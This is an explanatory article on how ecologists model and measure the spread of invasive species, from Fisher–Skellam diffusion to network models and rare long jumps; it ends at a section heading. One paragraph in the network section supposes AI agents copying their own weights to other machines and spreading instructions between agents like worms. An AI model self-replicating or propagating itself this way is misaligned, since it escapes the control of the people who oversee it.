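# Models of how invasions spread, from diffusion to long-distance jumps and networks

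## Terms and measurements used in spread models

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species, on purpose or by accident, to a region where it did not live before, and the species takes hold and expands. House sparrows spread across North America this way, and muskrats spread across much of Europe. Spread models are the equations and simulations ecologists use to calculate how fast such a population occupies new ground, and in what pattern. The oldest models treat the population like a drop of ink spreading in water. Later ones add rare long jumps, transport by boats and lorries, or a network of ports and roads. Ecologists use these models to forecast where a pest will appear next and to decide where control is worth the money. Much of the same mathematics describes epidemics, and people have also applied it to software.

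### Arrival, establishment and spread

Ecologists divide an invasion into stages. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, lists four under *invasion stages* (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), separated by barriers that a species has to overcome. Insect ecologists often use three. Liebhold and Tobin (2008), in *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*, define arrival as the transport of a species to areas outside its native range, and establishment as growth to a level at which natural extinction is highly unlikely. Spread is the expansion of the range after establishment. *Population processes during establishment and spread of invading species*, a paper on survey and detection programmes, defines establishment as the opposite of extinction.

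Each stage depends on different factors. Arrival depends on cargo, ballast water and the nursery trade, while establishment depends on whether a handful of individuals find food, mates and a tolerable winter. *The Mathematics Behind Biological Invasions*, a set of lecture slides by Lewis, lists "can it establish itself?" and "will it spread, and at what speed?" as separate questions. Spread models mostly address only the second. The modeller assumes a viable population at a given place and date and calculates how it spreads from there.

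Treating spread as a stage that follows introduction and establishment is a simplification that fits an invasion as a whole better than its parts. Every seed that lands ten kilometres ahead of the main population has to establish itself again. *The spread of non-native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes dispersal, the movement of seeds, eggs or animals, from spread, which also requires the newcomers to survive and breed. A beetle that reaches a port on a container ship and starves there has dispersed, but its species' range has not grown. New introductions from abroad also continue during the spread stage, and on a map they can be very hard to tell from long jumps within the new range.

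### Growth and movement

Liebhold and Tobin describe spread as population growth coupled with dispersal, and nearly every model in the field has those two parts.

The growth rate, r, is the rate per individual at which a sparse population increases. Yeast that doubles every two hours in fresh dough has an r of about 0.35 per hour, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by two hours. This value doesn't depend on how much yeast the baker started with. Growth slows later as the sugar runs short, but r refers to growth before crowding, because an invader usually meets uncrowded conditions at the edge of its range.

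Spread models represent movement with a dispersal kernel, the probability distribution of distances between where an individual starts and where it settles. For example, most apples from a garden tree come to rest within a couple of metres of the trunk, a few roll to the fence, and occasionally someone takes one on a train and throws the core out of the window. The probabilities of the longest distances are the hardest to measure because such moves are rarely observed, yet Haubrock and colleagues count the outsized influence of rare long moves among the most important findings of past research.

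They also write the two parts as a single equation:

n(x, t+1) = ∫ f(n(y, t)) · k(y, x) dy

Here n(y, t) is the number of individuals at place y in year t. The function f turns that number into next year's recruits, and the kernel k(y, x) gives the share of them that moves from y to x. The integral adds the contributions from every y. In the simplest model of this family, with random movement and uniform ground, the population advances at a constant speed of 2√(rD), where D measures how quickly individuals scatter.

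Suppose ten plants of an annual weed grow in one of a row of gardens. Each plant leaves three offspring and dies, and 80% of the offspring stay in the same garden while 10% go to each of the gardens next door. After a year, the first garden holds 24 plants and each neighbouring garden holds 3. After two years, the first garden averages 59.4 plants, each neighbouring garden 14.4, and the next gardens out 0.9 each. A neighbour who notices a single plant will say the weed arrived in year one, but a neighbour who notices nothing until there are five will say year two.

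The front, the advancing edge of the occupied area, is defined only relative to a chosen detection density. In the simplest models, observers who use different thresholds place the front in different locations but eventually measure the same speed. Scale is a bigger problem because, as Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues point out in *Living on the edge*, a front that looks like a single wave on a coarse map can break up into several separate patches on a fine one.

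Epidemiologists usually use a different measure, the reproduction number R, which is the average number of new infections or copies that one infection or copy produces. If everyone in an office who catches a cold passes it to two colleagues, R is 2. If R stays below 1, the cold dies out. The speed of spread also depends on the generation interval, the time between one infection and those it causes. When that interval has a fixed length T, the growth rate is r = ln R / T. With an R of 2, r is 0.23 per day if the interval is three days and 0.05 per day if it is two weeks. The garden weed has an R of 3 and an interval of one year, so its r is about 1.1 per year.

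### How ecologists measure a range

Ecologists have to estimate the speed of an invasion from records of where and when the species was found, because nobody observes r or the kernel directly across a continent.

The simplest measure of spread is the distance from the presumed point of introduction to the furthest record, plotted year by year. It needs very little data, but each point depends on one specimen, so a stray individual or a misidentified plant can move the apparent edge by a hundred kilometres.

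The other common measure uses the whole occupied area. If a population spreads outward in a circle at a constant speed v, its radius after t years is vt and its area is πv²t². Plotted against time, the area curves upward even though the speed is constant. The square root of the area is √π · v · t, which plots as a straight line from zero at the starting date. An invader that occupies 100, 400 and 900 square kilometres after 10, 20 and 30 years has square roots of 10, 20 and 30 kilometres. The slope is 1 kilometre per year, and dividing by √π (about 1.77) gives a front speed of 0.56 kilometres per year.

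On a plot of the square root of invaded area against time, a straight line means the invasion is spreading at constant speed. If the line bends upward, the radius grows by more each year and the invasion is accelerating. If it flattens, the usual reason is that suitable habitat is running out. Haubrock and colleagues describe the typical course of an invasion as a slow lag phase, then rapid expansion, then saturation. The shape of the habitat also affects the plot. An invasion that spreads inland from a coast in a half-circle still gives a straight line, but with a smaller slope. A plant confined to a river bank occupies a strip whose area grows in proportion to time, so the line flattens even though the plant advances at constant speed. Distance is a better measure for such species.

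Real ranges have gaps, so the area method measures how much ground a species occupies and ignores where that ground lies. Sandvik (2019), in *Expansion Speed as a Generic Measure of Spread for Alien Species*, divides the map into squares of 2 by 2 kilometres, adds up the area of the occupied ones and calculates the radius of a circle with the same area. He defines expansion speed as the yearly increase in that radius. The method works even for a species with no front, such as a garden plant that people carry from town to town within a fixed outer boundary, but it does not measure how fast the species travels.

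It is hard to test which method is most accurate on real invasions because nobody knows their true speed. Gilbert and Liebhold (2010), in *Comparing methods for measuring the rate of spread of invading populations*, therefore simulated invasions with known speeds, varied the number and arrangement of sampling points, and checked which method recovered the correct speed. A regression of distance from the origin on the date of first detection, which uses every site and not just the furthest, was the most reliable when sampling points were few or clustered or the invaded area had an irregular shape. Boundary displacement, which measures how far the edge of the range moves between surveys, needs denser sampling, but it gives the speed at a particular moment and does not require decades of records.

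The best-documented test case is the spongy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, which older sources call the gypsy moth and which is still invading North America. *Estimating spread rates of non-native species* (Tobin, Liebhold and colleagues, 2015) uses it to demonstrate square-root regression, distance regression and boundary displacement. *Comparison of methods for estimating the spread of a non-indigenous species* (Tobin, Liebhold and Roberts, 2007) compares county records of the moth's presence or absence, which go back to 1900, with data from extensive grids of pheromone traps, which began in 1981. The overall rates of spread differed little, though the traps cost far more, which suggests that poor data can still give a usable estimate of the overall rate.

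A single rate of spread can leave out a lot of variation. According to figures compiled by Haubrock and colleagues, the house sparrow's range grew by between 6 and more than 100 kilometres a year in Australia, while the averages were 17 in the United States and 28 in Europe.

### When the survey changes and the range does not

All these plots show where people have found a species, which is a smaller area than the species occupies, and people often find it some time after it arrives. These differences might not matter much if people searched equally thoroughly everywhere and at all times, but they rarely do.

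In *Reconstructing the spread of invasive plants*, Delisle, Lavoie and colleagues (2003) used dried plants from herbaria in Québec and Ottawa to measure how collecting can distort estimates of spread. They took 5,557 specimens of wetland plants from Québec, about half from six invading species and half from five native species whose ranges were not expanding, and counted the 10-by-10-kilometre squares in which collectors had found them up to each year. The count for the native plants rose slowly until 1890, climbed fairly steadily for a century and levelled off after 1990, an S-shaped curve that could easily be mistaken for an invasion. It rose because botanists were learning where the plants grew, not because the plants were spreading. Québec had few botanists before 1920 and some very energetic ones in the 1930s. Fuel rationing in the Second World War reduced field trips, and interest in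 this kind of collecting declined after 1985.

Their correction divides the number of squares with the invader each year by the number with any of the native plants. If the ratio rises, the invader is gaining faster than better searching alone would explain and is very probably spreading, but if the ratio is level, one cannot tell. For the common reed, *Phragmites australis*, the slope of the raw curve did not differ significantly from that of the native plants, but the ratio showed a clear period of expansion from 1963 to 1984. The ratio can also mislead, as in 1985, when it jumped because researchers studying the reed's chromosomes collected many specimens.

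Constant search effort still makes a steady spread look like an accelerating one. In Sandvik's example, a species' true radius grows by 500 metres a year, and observers find 5% of the still-undiscovered occupied squares each year. The known radius at first grows by √0.05 × 500, or about 112 metres a year, and this rate rises towards 500 as the backlog of undiscovered squares builds up. The known radius eventually lags the true one by about 19 years, and after 75 years the observers have found 738 of 1,172 occupied squares. If searching starts suddenly, the apparent acceleration is greater because decades of unnoticed spread enter the record within a few years.

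The opposite error can occur if observers lose interest while a species' spread is accelerating. The falling rate of discovery offsets the rising speed, and the plot may look straight or even flat. Sandvik's model allows the detection rate to change once, or to follow the collecting effort for a larger group of species, much as in the Québec study. Both options require some outside information about who was looking and when.

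Survey effort matters to one of the main disputes about spread, which is how common acceleration is. Lewis cites a count by the ecologist Mark Williamson in which 36 of 70 data sets on weeds showed evidence of acceleration. The count does not show how many of the 36 would still curve upward after a correction for survey effort.

### Places as nodes

A water weed may reach a lake 300 kilometres away sooner than a nearby pond if two hundred trailered boats travel to that lake every summer. Network models account for this by representing places such as lakes, ports or cities as nodes, and the traffic between them as links. Each node is either invaded or not, and the chance that the invasion spreads from one node to another depends on how much traffic connects them. Modellers count invaded nodes instead of measuring occupied area, and track the order in which nodes are invaded instead of the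 advance of a smooth front. Haubrock and colleagues credit network models with finding bottlenecks and hubs (unusually well-connected nodes), which models of continuous space often miss.

Computers also form a network, and some programs on them can now act with little supervision. An AI agent is a language model with tools and instructions that let it act over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. The model's weights are the numerical parameters it learned in training, and running the model on another machine requires copying them there.

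People have asked whether spread models apply to AI agents that copy themselves, because such agents would both reproduce and move. An agent that transfers its weights to a second machine and starts them running has in effect reproduced. If the copy does the same, growth rate and reproduction number have a plain meaning. The same question arose much earlier for computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Text can also spread without any weights moving, when one agent passes it to another that adopts it and sends it on. In both cases the thing that spreads needs a host, meaning a machine able to run the copy or an agent able to take up the instruction. A kernel of distances in kilometres would describe very little of this movement, since a file crosses an ocean about as easily as a room. Network models look more promising, though experiments on self-copying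 agents are recent, while invasion ecologists have a century of moth records.

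## The Fisher–Skellam model and its constant front speed

The standard model of spread across continuous ground comes from genetics. Fisher (1937), in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes*, asked how a favourable gene spreads through a population living along a line, such as a coast. In the same year Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov (1937), in *Studies of the Diffusion with the Increasing Quantity of the Substance*, treated a more general version of the same equation and proved what speed it leads to. In their biological example, a gene makes its carriers one part in ten thousand more likely to survive, and individuals typically move a kilometre per generation. The gene then advances only ten metres per generation. People now call the equation Fisher–KPP, after all four authors. According to the textbook chapter *Biological Waves*, a chemist named Luther had already presented a speed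 formula of the same form at a conference in 1906, for waves in chemical reactions.

Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, applied this mathematics to animals and plants. He added population growth to random movement and pointed out that the resulting equation was Fisher's, with population density in place of gene frequency.

### The equation

Along a line, the equation is

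∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + r u (1 − u/K)

u is the population density at place x and time t, and K is the carrying capacity, the density at which the population stops growing. The left side is the rate at which density changes at one place. The first term on the right describes movement and the second describes growth.

The growth term is logistic, meaning that the growth rate per head falls linearly as population density rises. This rate is 99% of r at 1% of carrying capacity, half of r at half capacity, and zero at full capacity.

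The movement term depends on the curvature of the density. Suppose three neighbouring stretches of river bank hold 10, 4 and 2 voles, and voles wander at random in both directions. The middle stretch holds fewer voles than the average of its two neighbours (6), so more voles enter it than leave. If the stretches held 10, 6 and 2, there would still be a net movement from the crowded end to the less crowded end, but the middle stretch would gain as many voles as it lost. Movement therefore changes the number at a place only where the density profile is curved, and D determines how fast. On a plane, the term adds the curvatures in two perpendicular directions.

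### From a spreading population to a speed

Skellam began with a walker on a line who steps left or right with equal probability. After many steps, the walker's possible positions form a bell curve, or Gaussian, whose variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. The same thing happens on a plane, and the details of the individual steps soon stop mattering. For an animal that starts at a given point and wanders at random, the probability of being further away than R after time t is

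exp(−R² / 4Dt)

Random movement on its own covers ground slowly, because the typical distance grows only with the square root of time. Skellam considered a wingless ground beetle with a mean squared displacement of one square yard per minute. After six months of moving without rest, the beetle is typically about 500 yards from its start, and the chance that it is more than a mile away is less than 8 in a million. The typical distance would reach 290 miles only after a million such six-month periods.

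Reproduction changes the result completely. If a single founder's descendants multiply exponentially, there are e^(rt) of them after time t. Multiplying this number by the probability above gives the expected number of individuals beyond distance R:

exp(rt − R² / 4Dt)

Skellam placed the edge of the population at the distance beyond which one would expect to find just one individual. The expected number equals 1 when the exponent is zero, so

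rt = R² / 4Dt
R² = 4rDt²
R = 2√(rD) · t

The radius grows at a constant speed of 2√(rD). Because r is measured per year and D in area per year, √(rD) is a distance per year. It is the only combination of r and D with units of speed, apart from constant multiples.

Skellam showed that a contour of any fixed population density eventually advances at the same speed.

For a mammal with r = 1 per year and D = 25 km² per year, the front advances at 2√(rD) = 10 km per year. An edge drawn with a thousand animals beyond it lies behind one drawn with a single animal beyond it. After a few decades, the gap between the two settles at about 35 km, and both move at practically the same speed.

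The front's speed is proportional to the square root of rD, so quadrupling either r or D only doubles the speed. This makes an invasion hard to slow: halving r takes the front in the example from 10 to 7.1 kilometres per year, and halving the speed requires cutting r by three quarters. The formula does not include the carrying capacity, so in this model thinning out a long-established population does not slow the front unless it also reduces growth or movement at the edge.

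### Why crowding leaves the speed unchanged

The derivation assumed unlimited exponential growth, which soon produces absurdly high densities. In the example, there would be more than a billion animals per square kilometre at the release point after 30 years. The logistic term prevents this, but it is not obvious that adding it should leave the speed unchanged.

Crowding cannot increase the front's speed. It only reduces growth, so a population with crowding can never get ahead of one without it that started from the same place (Hallatschek Lab, *Traveling waves*). The speed therefore cannot exceed 2√(rD) if the population starts within a bounded area.

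There is also a lower limit. Far out at the edge, u/K is so small that growth is practically exponential. Suppose the density there falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate s, and the whole profile moves at a constant speed c without changing shape:

u = A · exp(−s(x − ct))

Putting this into the equation without the crowding term gives cs = r + Ds², or

c = r/s + Ds

The first part, r/s, is large when the slope s is gentle, and the second, Ds, is large when it is steep. Their sum is smallest at s = √(r/D), where each part equals √(rD) and the speed is 2√(rD). Any wave slower than this would have a density that swings above and below zero at its leading edge, which is impossible because there can't be a negative number of animals.

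Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov proved the result for a population that starts at full density on one side of a line and at zero on the other. Their proof applies to logistic growth and to other growth functions that are positive at every density between zero and carrying capacity and steepest at zero density. The second condition makes growth per head fastest where the population is sparse. Under these conditions, one can calculate the front's speed from the simplified equation without crowding, a property Lewis calls linear determinacy.

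The full equation also has waves that travel faster than 2√(rD), but they need a starting population that already extends over the whole line, thinning out gradually. Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov explained them by considering what happens with no movement at all. The population still grows everywhere, and places that start with fewer individuals take longer to reach a given density. The point where the population reaches that density therefore moves along the line, at a speed that can be as high as one likes, even though no individuals move. Simpson and McCue (2024), in *Fisher-KPP-type models of biological invasion*, reproduced the effect in simulations, using units where 2√(rD) equals 2. A starting population with a gently sloping tail produced a front with a speed of 3.00, while one with a steep tail had reached 1.97 by the end. An invader that starts from one harbour or one cage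 has no gently sloping tail ahead of it, so the minimum speed applies.

Even on uniform ground, the model's front starts out slower than this speed and gradually accelerates toward it over a short period. *Biological Waves* points out that a population spreading in a circle is even slower at first, because a strongly curved front has to supply a ring of new ground that is longer than the front itself. As the circle grows, its edge becomes straighter and the difference disappears.

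Kolmogorov, Petrovsky and Piskunov found that the width of the front, the zone of intermediate densities, is proportional to √(D/r). The front of their slowly spreading gene is on the order of 100 kilometres wide. An invader with r = 0.25 and D = 100 advances at the same 10 kilometres per year as the mammal above, but its front is four times as wide. A wide, sparse front is easier for surveyors to miss.

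### Estimating D

The growth rate can come from a life table, which lists survival and births by age. To estimate D, ecologists usually mark animals, release them among traps and measure how far from the release point they turn up. In two dimensions, the average squared distance after time t is 4Dt, so dividing it by 4t gives D.

Suppose traps catch five marked beetles ten days after release, at 100, 200, 200, 300 and 400 metres. The squared distances average 68,000 m², and dividing by 4t, or 40 days, gives a D of 1,700 m² per day. The beetle at 400 metres contributes nearly half of the sum of squared distances, so the estimate would have been far lower if the outermost traps had stood at 350 metres. The course notes *Diffusion Models* describe an estimate based on the mean distance, which is somewhat less sensitive to one distant individual. For a Gaussian on a plane, the mean distance is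 √(πDt), so D for the same five beetles is about 1,800 m² per day.

Authors write the movement term with different factors, and mixing them up produces large errors. The average squared distance is 2Dt along a line but 4Dt on a plane. Instead of D, Skellam uses a², the mean squared distance per generation, and his movement term has the factor a²/2 for a coastline and a²/4 for open country. His formula for the speed on a plane is a√r, where r is the growth rate. It has no 2 in front because a equals 2√D. In the mammal example, a² is 100 km² per year. Someone who used that figure as D in 2√(rD) would predict 20 kilometres per year instead of 10. The time units also have to match, since combining a yearly r with a D per generation gives a meaningless number.

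### The muskrat in central Europe

Skellam's test case was the muskrat, a North American rodent. According to *Diffusion Models*, it was introduced to Europe near Prague in 1905. Skellam used a map published in 1930 that showed the apparent boundary of the muskrat's range in various years. He had no measurements of density across the range, and remarked that there is rarely enough information to draw more than one contour, the one where a population becomes too sparse for people to notice.

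If that boundary is a contour of constant density, the model predicts a straight line when the square root of the area is plotted against time. He measured the areas and got a very nearly straight line. The boundaries on the map were irregular, but using the whole area averages out the bulges and dents.

The plot is good evidence that the muskrat's range grew at a steady overall rate. It is weaker evidence for the diffusion model, because any process with a constant speed would have given a straight line. Skellam did not estimate r and D for muskrats independently and check that 2√(rD) matched the slope, but ecologists later made this comparison for muskrats and other species. The steady rate is also an average, and *Diffusion Models* gives rates for the muskrat front that range from 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres per year.

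### The assumptions and what they exclude

The constant speed depends on four assumptions.

- The habitat is uniform, and r and D stay the same everywhere and at all times. This excludes mountain ranges, patches of farmland, bad winters and a population that evolves to disperse faster as it spreads. Skellam himself worked out one effect of patchy habitat. In a strip of good ground with lethal ground on both sides, a population dies out if the strip is narrower than π√(D/r), because too many individuals wander out of it. For the mammal in the example, that is about 16 kilometres.
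- Individuals move by many small random steps with no preferred direction. As Lewis notes, this amounts to a Gaussian dispersal kernel, which makes long moves almost impossible. The example mammal has a chance of about 1 in 8,000 of moving more than 30 kilometres in a year, and about 1 in 70 billion of moving more than 50. A ride on a lorry is therefore outside the model. Skellam was aware of the problem, and his own calculation for oaks led him to conclude that birds must have carried the acorns. The assumption also excludes steady winds and currents. A drift of 1 kilometre per year to the east would give the example population a speed of 11 kilometres per year eastward and 9 westward.
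- Growth per head is fastest where the population is sparsest. This excludes species whose scattered individuals fail to find mates, and for them the formula can fail.
- Chance plays no part. Density is a smooth quantity that can take any value, so the model excludes a founding pair that happens to drown, and also the lucky pair that survives against the odds.

Skellam defended treating movement as random even for animals that clearly choose where to go. He argued that most of them perceive only a small area compared with the distances they can travel, and that a long series of reactions to local conditions is hardly distinguishable from blind wandering. This is plausible for a beetle in a field but much less so for muskrats, which follow rivers.

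### The leading edge

Because the model treats the population as a smooth density, it gives a density above zero at every distance as soon as the population starts to spread. One year after the release of a single example mammal, the expected number of its descendants more than 200 kilometres away is about 10⁻¹⁷³. No survey could detect this, and a modeller can leave it off a map by choosing a sensible detection density. It is harder to ignore in the mathematics, because the growth of these tiny fractions of an animal at the edge sets the speed of the front.

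Simpson and McCue regard the missing edge as a limitation, since many biological fronts, especially in experiments with cells, have a clear position. They review two ways to give the model a sharp front. One is the Porous-Fisher model, in which movement depends on crowding, so individuals hardly move where they are sparse and the flow stops at zero density. A population that starts in a bounded area then has a definite edge, beyond which the density is exactly zero. The front also moves much more slowly. If D is the mobility at full density, its speed is √(rD/2), which for the example values is 3.5 kilometres per year instead of 10.

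The Fisher–Stefan model keeps ordinary diffusion but treats the edge as a moving boundary, as physicists do for the surface of melting ice. The density is zero at the boundary, which moves at a rate proportional to how steeply the density rises behind it. This front can advance more slowly than 2√(rD) and can also retreat, which a Fisher–KPP front never does. The constant of proportionality is an extra parameter that r and D do not determine, so researchers would have to estimate it for each species.

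## How well diffusion models predicted observed invasions

Ecologists have tested the diffusion model against real invasions in two ways, which people often confuse. They have checked whether the radius of the range grows linearly with time, as Skellam's plot showed for the muskrat. They have also checked whether the front moves at the predicted speed, 2√(rD), using values of r and D from separate measurements.

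An invasion can spread at a constant speed, giving a straight line on a plot of distance against time, even if it doesn't meet all the assumptions of the diffusion model. *The Dynamics of Invasion Waves* (Metz, Mollison and van den Bosch, 1999) keeps most of those assumptions, such as uniform ground, but still derives a constant speed for many different patterns of breeding ages and dispersal distances.

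The speed is a much harder test, provided that D is not estimated from the spread itself. Data on movement are scarce, and D can instead be calculated from the observed speed v as D = v²/4r. The model then reproduces that speed whether or not the species spreads by diffusion, so the agreement is not evidence for the model. For example, an invader with an r of 0.5 per year that advances 12 kilometres per year gets a D of 72 km² per year, and putting 72 back into 2√(rD) gives 12 again. A fitted D can still be useful if someone checks whether it holds in another region.

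### The muskrat, the cabbage white and the cereal leaf beetle

Andow, Kareiva and colleagues (1990), in *Spread of invading organisms*, compared predicted with observed spread for the muskrat in Europe and for two European insects that invaded North America, the cabbage white butterfly and the cereal leaf beetle. They estimated the model's parameters independently of the observed spread, taking the growth rate r from data on survival and reproduction, and the diffusion coefficient D from studies of how far individual animals moved, such as mark-recapture experiments.

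| Species | r (per year) | D (km² per year) | Predicted speed (km per year) | Observed speed (km per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muskrat | 0.2–1.1 | 51–230 | 6.4–31.8 | 0.9–25.4 |
| Cabbage white butterfly | 9–31.5 | 4.8–129 | 13–127 | 15–170 |
| Cereal leaf beetle | 1.6–1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6–1.7 | 26.5–89.5 |

The lowest predicted speed for each species combines the lowest r with the lowest D, and the highest combines the highest values.

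For the muskrat and the butterfly, the ranges of predicted and observed speeds largely overlap. This is a success, since the inputs came from individual animals and the invasions covered large parts of a continent. But the highest predicted speed is five times the lowest for the muskrat and nearly ten times the lowest for the butterfly, so invasions at quite different speeds would also have matched the predictions. Some muskrat fronts moved far more slowly than the lowest prediction, and the fastest butterfly fronts moved faster than the highest.

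The beetle's fronts moved at least 15 times as fast as predicted. No plausible error in r could account for this. With a D of 0.4, a front speed of 26.5 kilometres per year would need an r of about 440 per year, but the measured value is below 2. The error must be in the movement term, D, which would have to be more than 200 times its measured value to give even the slowest observed speed. Andow and colleagues attributed the gap to long-distance movement that the local studies had missed. A study of beetles flying between neighbouring fields cannot record those carried away by wind or in loads of hay.

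### The sea otter

The California sea otter is a simpler case because it lives in a narrow strip along the coast. Hunters had nearly exterminated it, and the survivors' descendants spread north and south from a short stretch of shore. Lubina and Levin (1988), in *The spread of a reinvading species*, found that the data fitted the classical pattern of distinct fronts advancing at constant rates. From 1938 to 1972, though, the northern front moved at about 1.4 kilometres per year and the southern one at about 3.1.

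Several explanations fit the two observed speeds equally well. Because speed depends on the square root of rD, either r or D could be 4.9 times as large in the south, with the other the same on both sides. If both are the same, a southward drift of 0.85 kilometres per year gives exactly the observed speeds by adding to the southern front's speed and subtracting from the northern front's. Lubina and Levin concluded that drift played at most a minor role and that estimated differences in D were enough to explain the speeds, with differences in mortality as the main rival explanation.

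*A reanalysis of competing hypotheses for the spread of the California sea otter* (2009) favors mortality as the explanation. It uses a model that follows otters through separate life stages, and shows that fairly small differences in survival could produce the disparity, especially if they affect more than one stage. Such differences can change r 4.9-fold because otters breed slowly. A population that grows by 6% a year has an r of 0.058, and one that grows by 1.2% has an r of 0.012. About five extra deaths a year per hundred otters would reduce the first growth rate to the second. Many estimates of otter survival are too imprecise to rule out differences of that size.

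The otter passes the test of constant speed, but the speeds alone only fix the product rD.

Later work on otters relies more on fitting models to data. *Diffusion modeling reveals effects of multiple release sites and human activity on a recolonizing apex predator* covers Southeast Alaska, where 413 otters released in the late 1960s have grown to more than 25,000. Its model lets movement vary from place to place and is fitted to repeated aerial surveys. This is a sensible way to learn where otters move quickly, but a good fit to the same surveys would not independently test the predicted speed.

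### The collared dove and the delay before dispersal

The Eurasian collared dove spread across Europe more slowly than the formula predicts. Ortega-Cejas, Fort and Méndez (2004), in *The Role of the Delay Time in the Modeling of Biological Range Expansions*, calculated a speed of 76 ± 19 kilometres per year from 2√(rD), against an observed 44 ± 3. They attribute the difference to the time a young bird needs to grow up. In Fisher's equation, newborns start to scatter at once, whereas a real dove stays in its parents' territory until it is nearly ready to breed. If T is the average time between birth and dispersal, which they equate with the generation time, their corrected speed is

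v = 2√(rD) / (1 + rT/2)

With an r of 0.29 per year and a T of 1.81 years, the denominator is 1.26 and the dove's predicted speed falls to 60 ± 19. Ortega-Cejas and colleagues recommend the correction whenever rT exceeds about 0.2. It matters for animals that multiply quickly, like the dove, and for those with long generations. For early farmers, with a generation of 25 years, it lowers the predicted speed from 1.4 to 1.0 kilometres per year, which matches the observed rate. The formula only holds while rT/2 is below 1, because beyond that point it wrongly predicts that faster growth slows the front.

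The dove is weaker evidence for the correction than it looks. The margins are one standard error, and the uncorrected prediction misses the observed speed by about 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. In addition, the growth rate comes from North American bird counts, while the other values come from Europe.

There is a theoretical difficulty too. A growth rate taken from yearly counts already includes the time that young birds spend growing up. Metz and colleagues give a formula for the case where all births happen at the same parental age T and dispersal distances are Gaussian:

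v = (σ/T) · √(2 ln R)

Here σ is the standard deviation of displacement in one direction, and R is the reproduction number. Since ln R = rT and D = σ²/2T, the speed is exactly 2√(rD), with no reduction for the delay. The equation that Ortega-Cejas and colleagues use gives a lower speed because it also limits how fast individuals can travel, so no front can exceed √(2D/T), about 75 kilometres per year for the dove. How much a delay slows the front therefore depends on the dispersal kernel and on how the modeller obtained r.

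Ortega-Cejas and colleagues also tested the corrected formula on the house finch in North America, where the correction is only about 2%. It predicted 28 ± 4 kilometres per year, and the observed speed was 28 ± 1. This close agreement depends on a growth rate of 2% a year, estimated from counts across the whole continent, including the west, where the finch is native. A sparse population at the eastern edge probably grew faster. If it grew with an r of 0.2, the formula would give more than 75 kilometres per year. Ortega-Cejas and colleagues also left out the first two points of the spread record, from before the front reached a steady speed. Other ecologists have attributed that early acceleration to an Allee effect, in which growth per head is lower at low density.

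### How often spread accelerates

Spread accelerated in 36 of the 70 weed data sets that Williamson counted, as cited by Lewis, so constant speed is probably a poor default for weeds. The other 34 may not have spread at constant speed either, since a short or noisy record can hide a curve. Not all of the 36 count against diffusion, because changes in survey effort can make spread appear to accelerate, and a diffusing population does accelerate early on. Acceleration that continues for many generations under steady search effort is much harder to explain by diffusion.

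Mineur, Davies and colleagues (2010) report in *Fronts, jumps and secondary introductions suggested as different invasion patterns in marine species* that spread rates increased over time. New introductions can make a species' occupied area grow faster even if no local front speeds up, for example when ships bring a seaweed to more harbours.

In their 2025 review, Haubrock and colleagues emphasise that spread depends strongly on context, even within one species, and describe a shift in the field towards assessing risk population by population. A value of D fitted in one country may therefore predict spread poorly in another.

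### The direction of the errors

The diffusion model has done reasonably well where most of the movement that drives the spread is short enough for field studies to measure. It can also overpredict, as it did for the dove, but it underpredicted the beetle's spread by a much larger margin. The beetle is only one species, but any organism that occasionally travels much further than a field study can follow is also likely to spread faster than the model predicts. For an insect that can ride in a load of hay, a speed based on local movement is better treated as a minimum.

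In *Predicting the rate of spread of introduced animals and plants*, Hengeveld and van den Bosch (1996) doubted that adding detail to the models would help. They thought the models of the time were still too simple but already needed more biological and environmental information than anyone could reasonably supply.

Even with better measurements of D, the model would predict too slow a spread for the beetle. Suppose one beetle in a thousand travels 100 kilometres in a year and the rest move as the field studies found. A study that recaptured 300 beetles would probably include none of the long-distance travellers. Counting them would raise D from 0.4 to 2.9 km² per year and the predicted speed from 1.7 to 4.7 kilometres per year, still far below the slowest observed front. Because D is based on an average of squared distances, it gives too little weight to the few beetles that land far ahead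 and start breeding there.

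## Rare long jumps and accelerating fronts

Other species besides the cereal leaf beetle have spread faster than studies of their movement would allow. In 1899 the British geologist Clement Reid pointed out the same problem with oaks. Ice-age cold had driven them out of Britain, and they probably had to travel about 600 miles to reach their present northern limit. Reid thought that oaks could hardly advance more than a yard a year by merely scattering their seed, because each new tree takes many seasons to bear acorns. At that pace they would have needed about a million years, but they had only had some thousands. *Reid's Paradox of Rapid Plant Migration* (Clark, Fastie and colleagues, 1998) gave the problem its name.

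### Reid's paradox

Skellam opened his paper with Reid's oaks and chose every number to favour a fast spread. He assumed a generation of only 60 years, which allows 300 generations between the retreat of the ice and Roman times, and up to 9 million mature daughter trees per oak. By his speed formula, the front advances by a√(ln R) per generation, where a is the root mean square distance between a mother tree and its daughters, and R is the number of mature daughters per tree. The logarithm of 9 million is about 16, so the oaks could advance by at most 4a per generation, or 1,200a in total. To cover 600 miles, a has to be at least half a mile, which is much further than an acorn falls from its tree. Lower fertility makes little difference, since with 9,000 daughters per oak, a only has to rise to about two thirds of a mile.

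This is why Skellam proposed that birds such as rooks helped spread acorns. He also allowed that oaks might have survived the ice in scattered pockets and so spread from much closer.

Fossil pollen has since extended the puzzle to many other trees. Clark, Fastie and colleagues report estimated speeds of 150 to 500 metres per year for Europe and North America after the ice age. Dispersal kernels fitted to seeds on the forest floor, over distances of 1 to 100 metres, predict only 1 to 30 metres per year. In a simulation of red maple, the researchers kept 95% of the seeds on the fitted kernel and gave the other 5% a long tail with an average distance of 200 metres, which produced speeds like those in the pollen record. *Why Trees Migrate So Fast* also finds that field data on seeds rule out spread by diffusion but are compatible with rapid spread through rare long moves.

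Showing that such moves happened is harder. Seed traps cannot measure the tail, so Clark, Fastie and colleagues asked how long a tail could be and still fit the trap data. Fairly long tails were compatible with the data for oaks, but less so for red maple. Oaks also have a plausible carrier, since blue jays bury acorns up to 4 kilometres from the parent tree. Hickories lack such a carrier because most jays cannot open the nuts, yet hickories seem to have spread north almost as fast as some species that have one. Small stands that survived near the ice could explain the hickories' apparent speed.

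### A speed formula for any kernel

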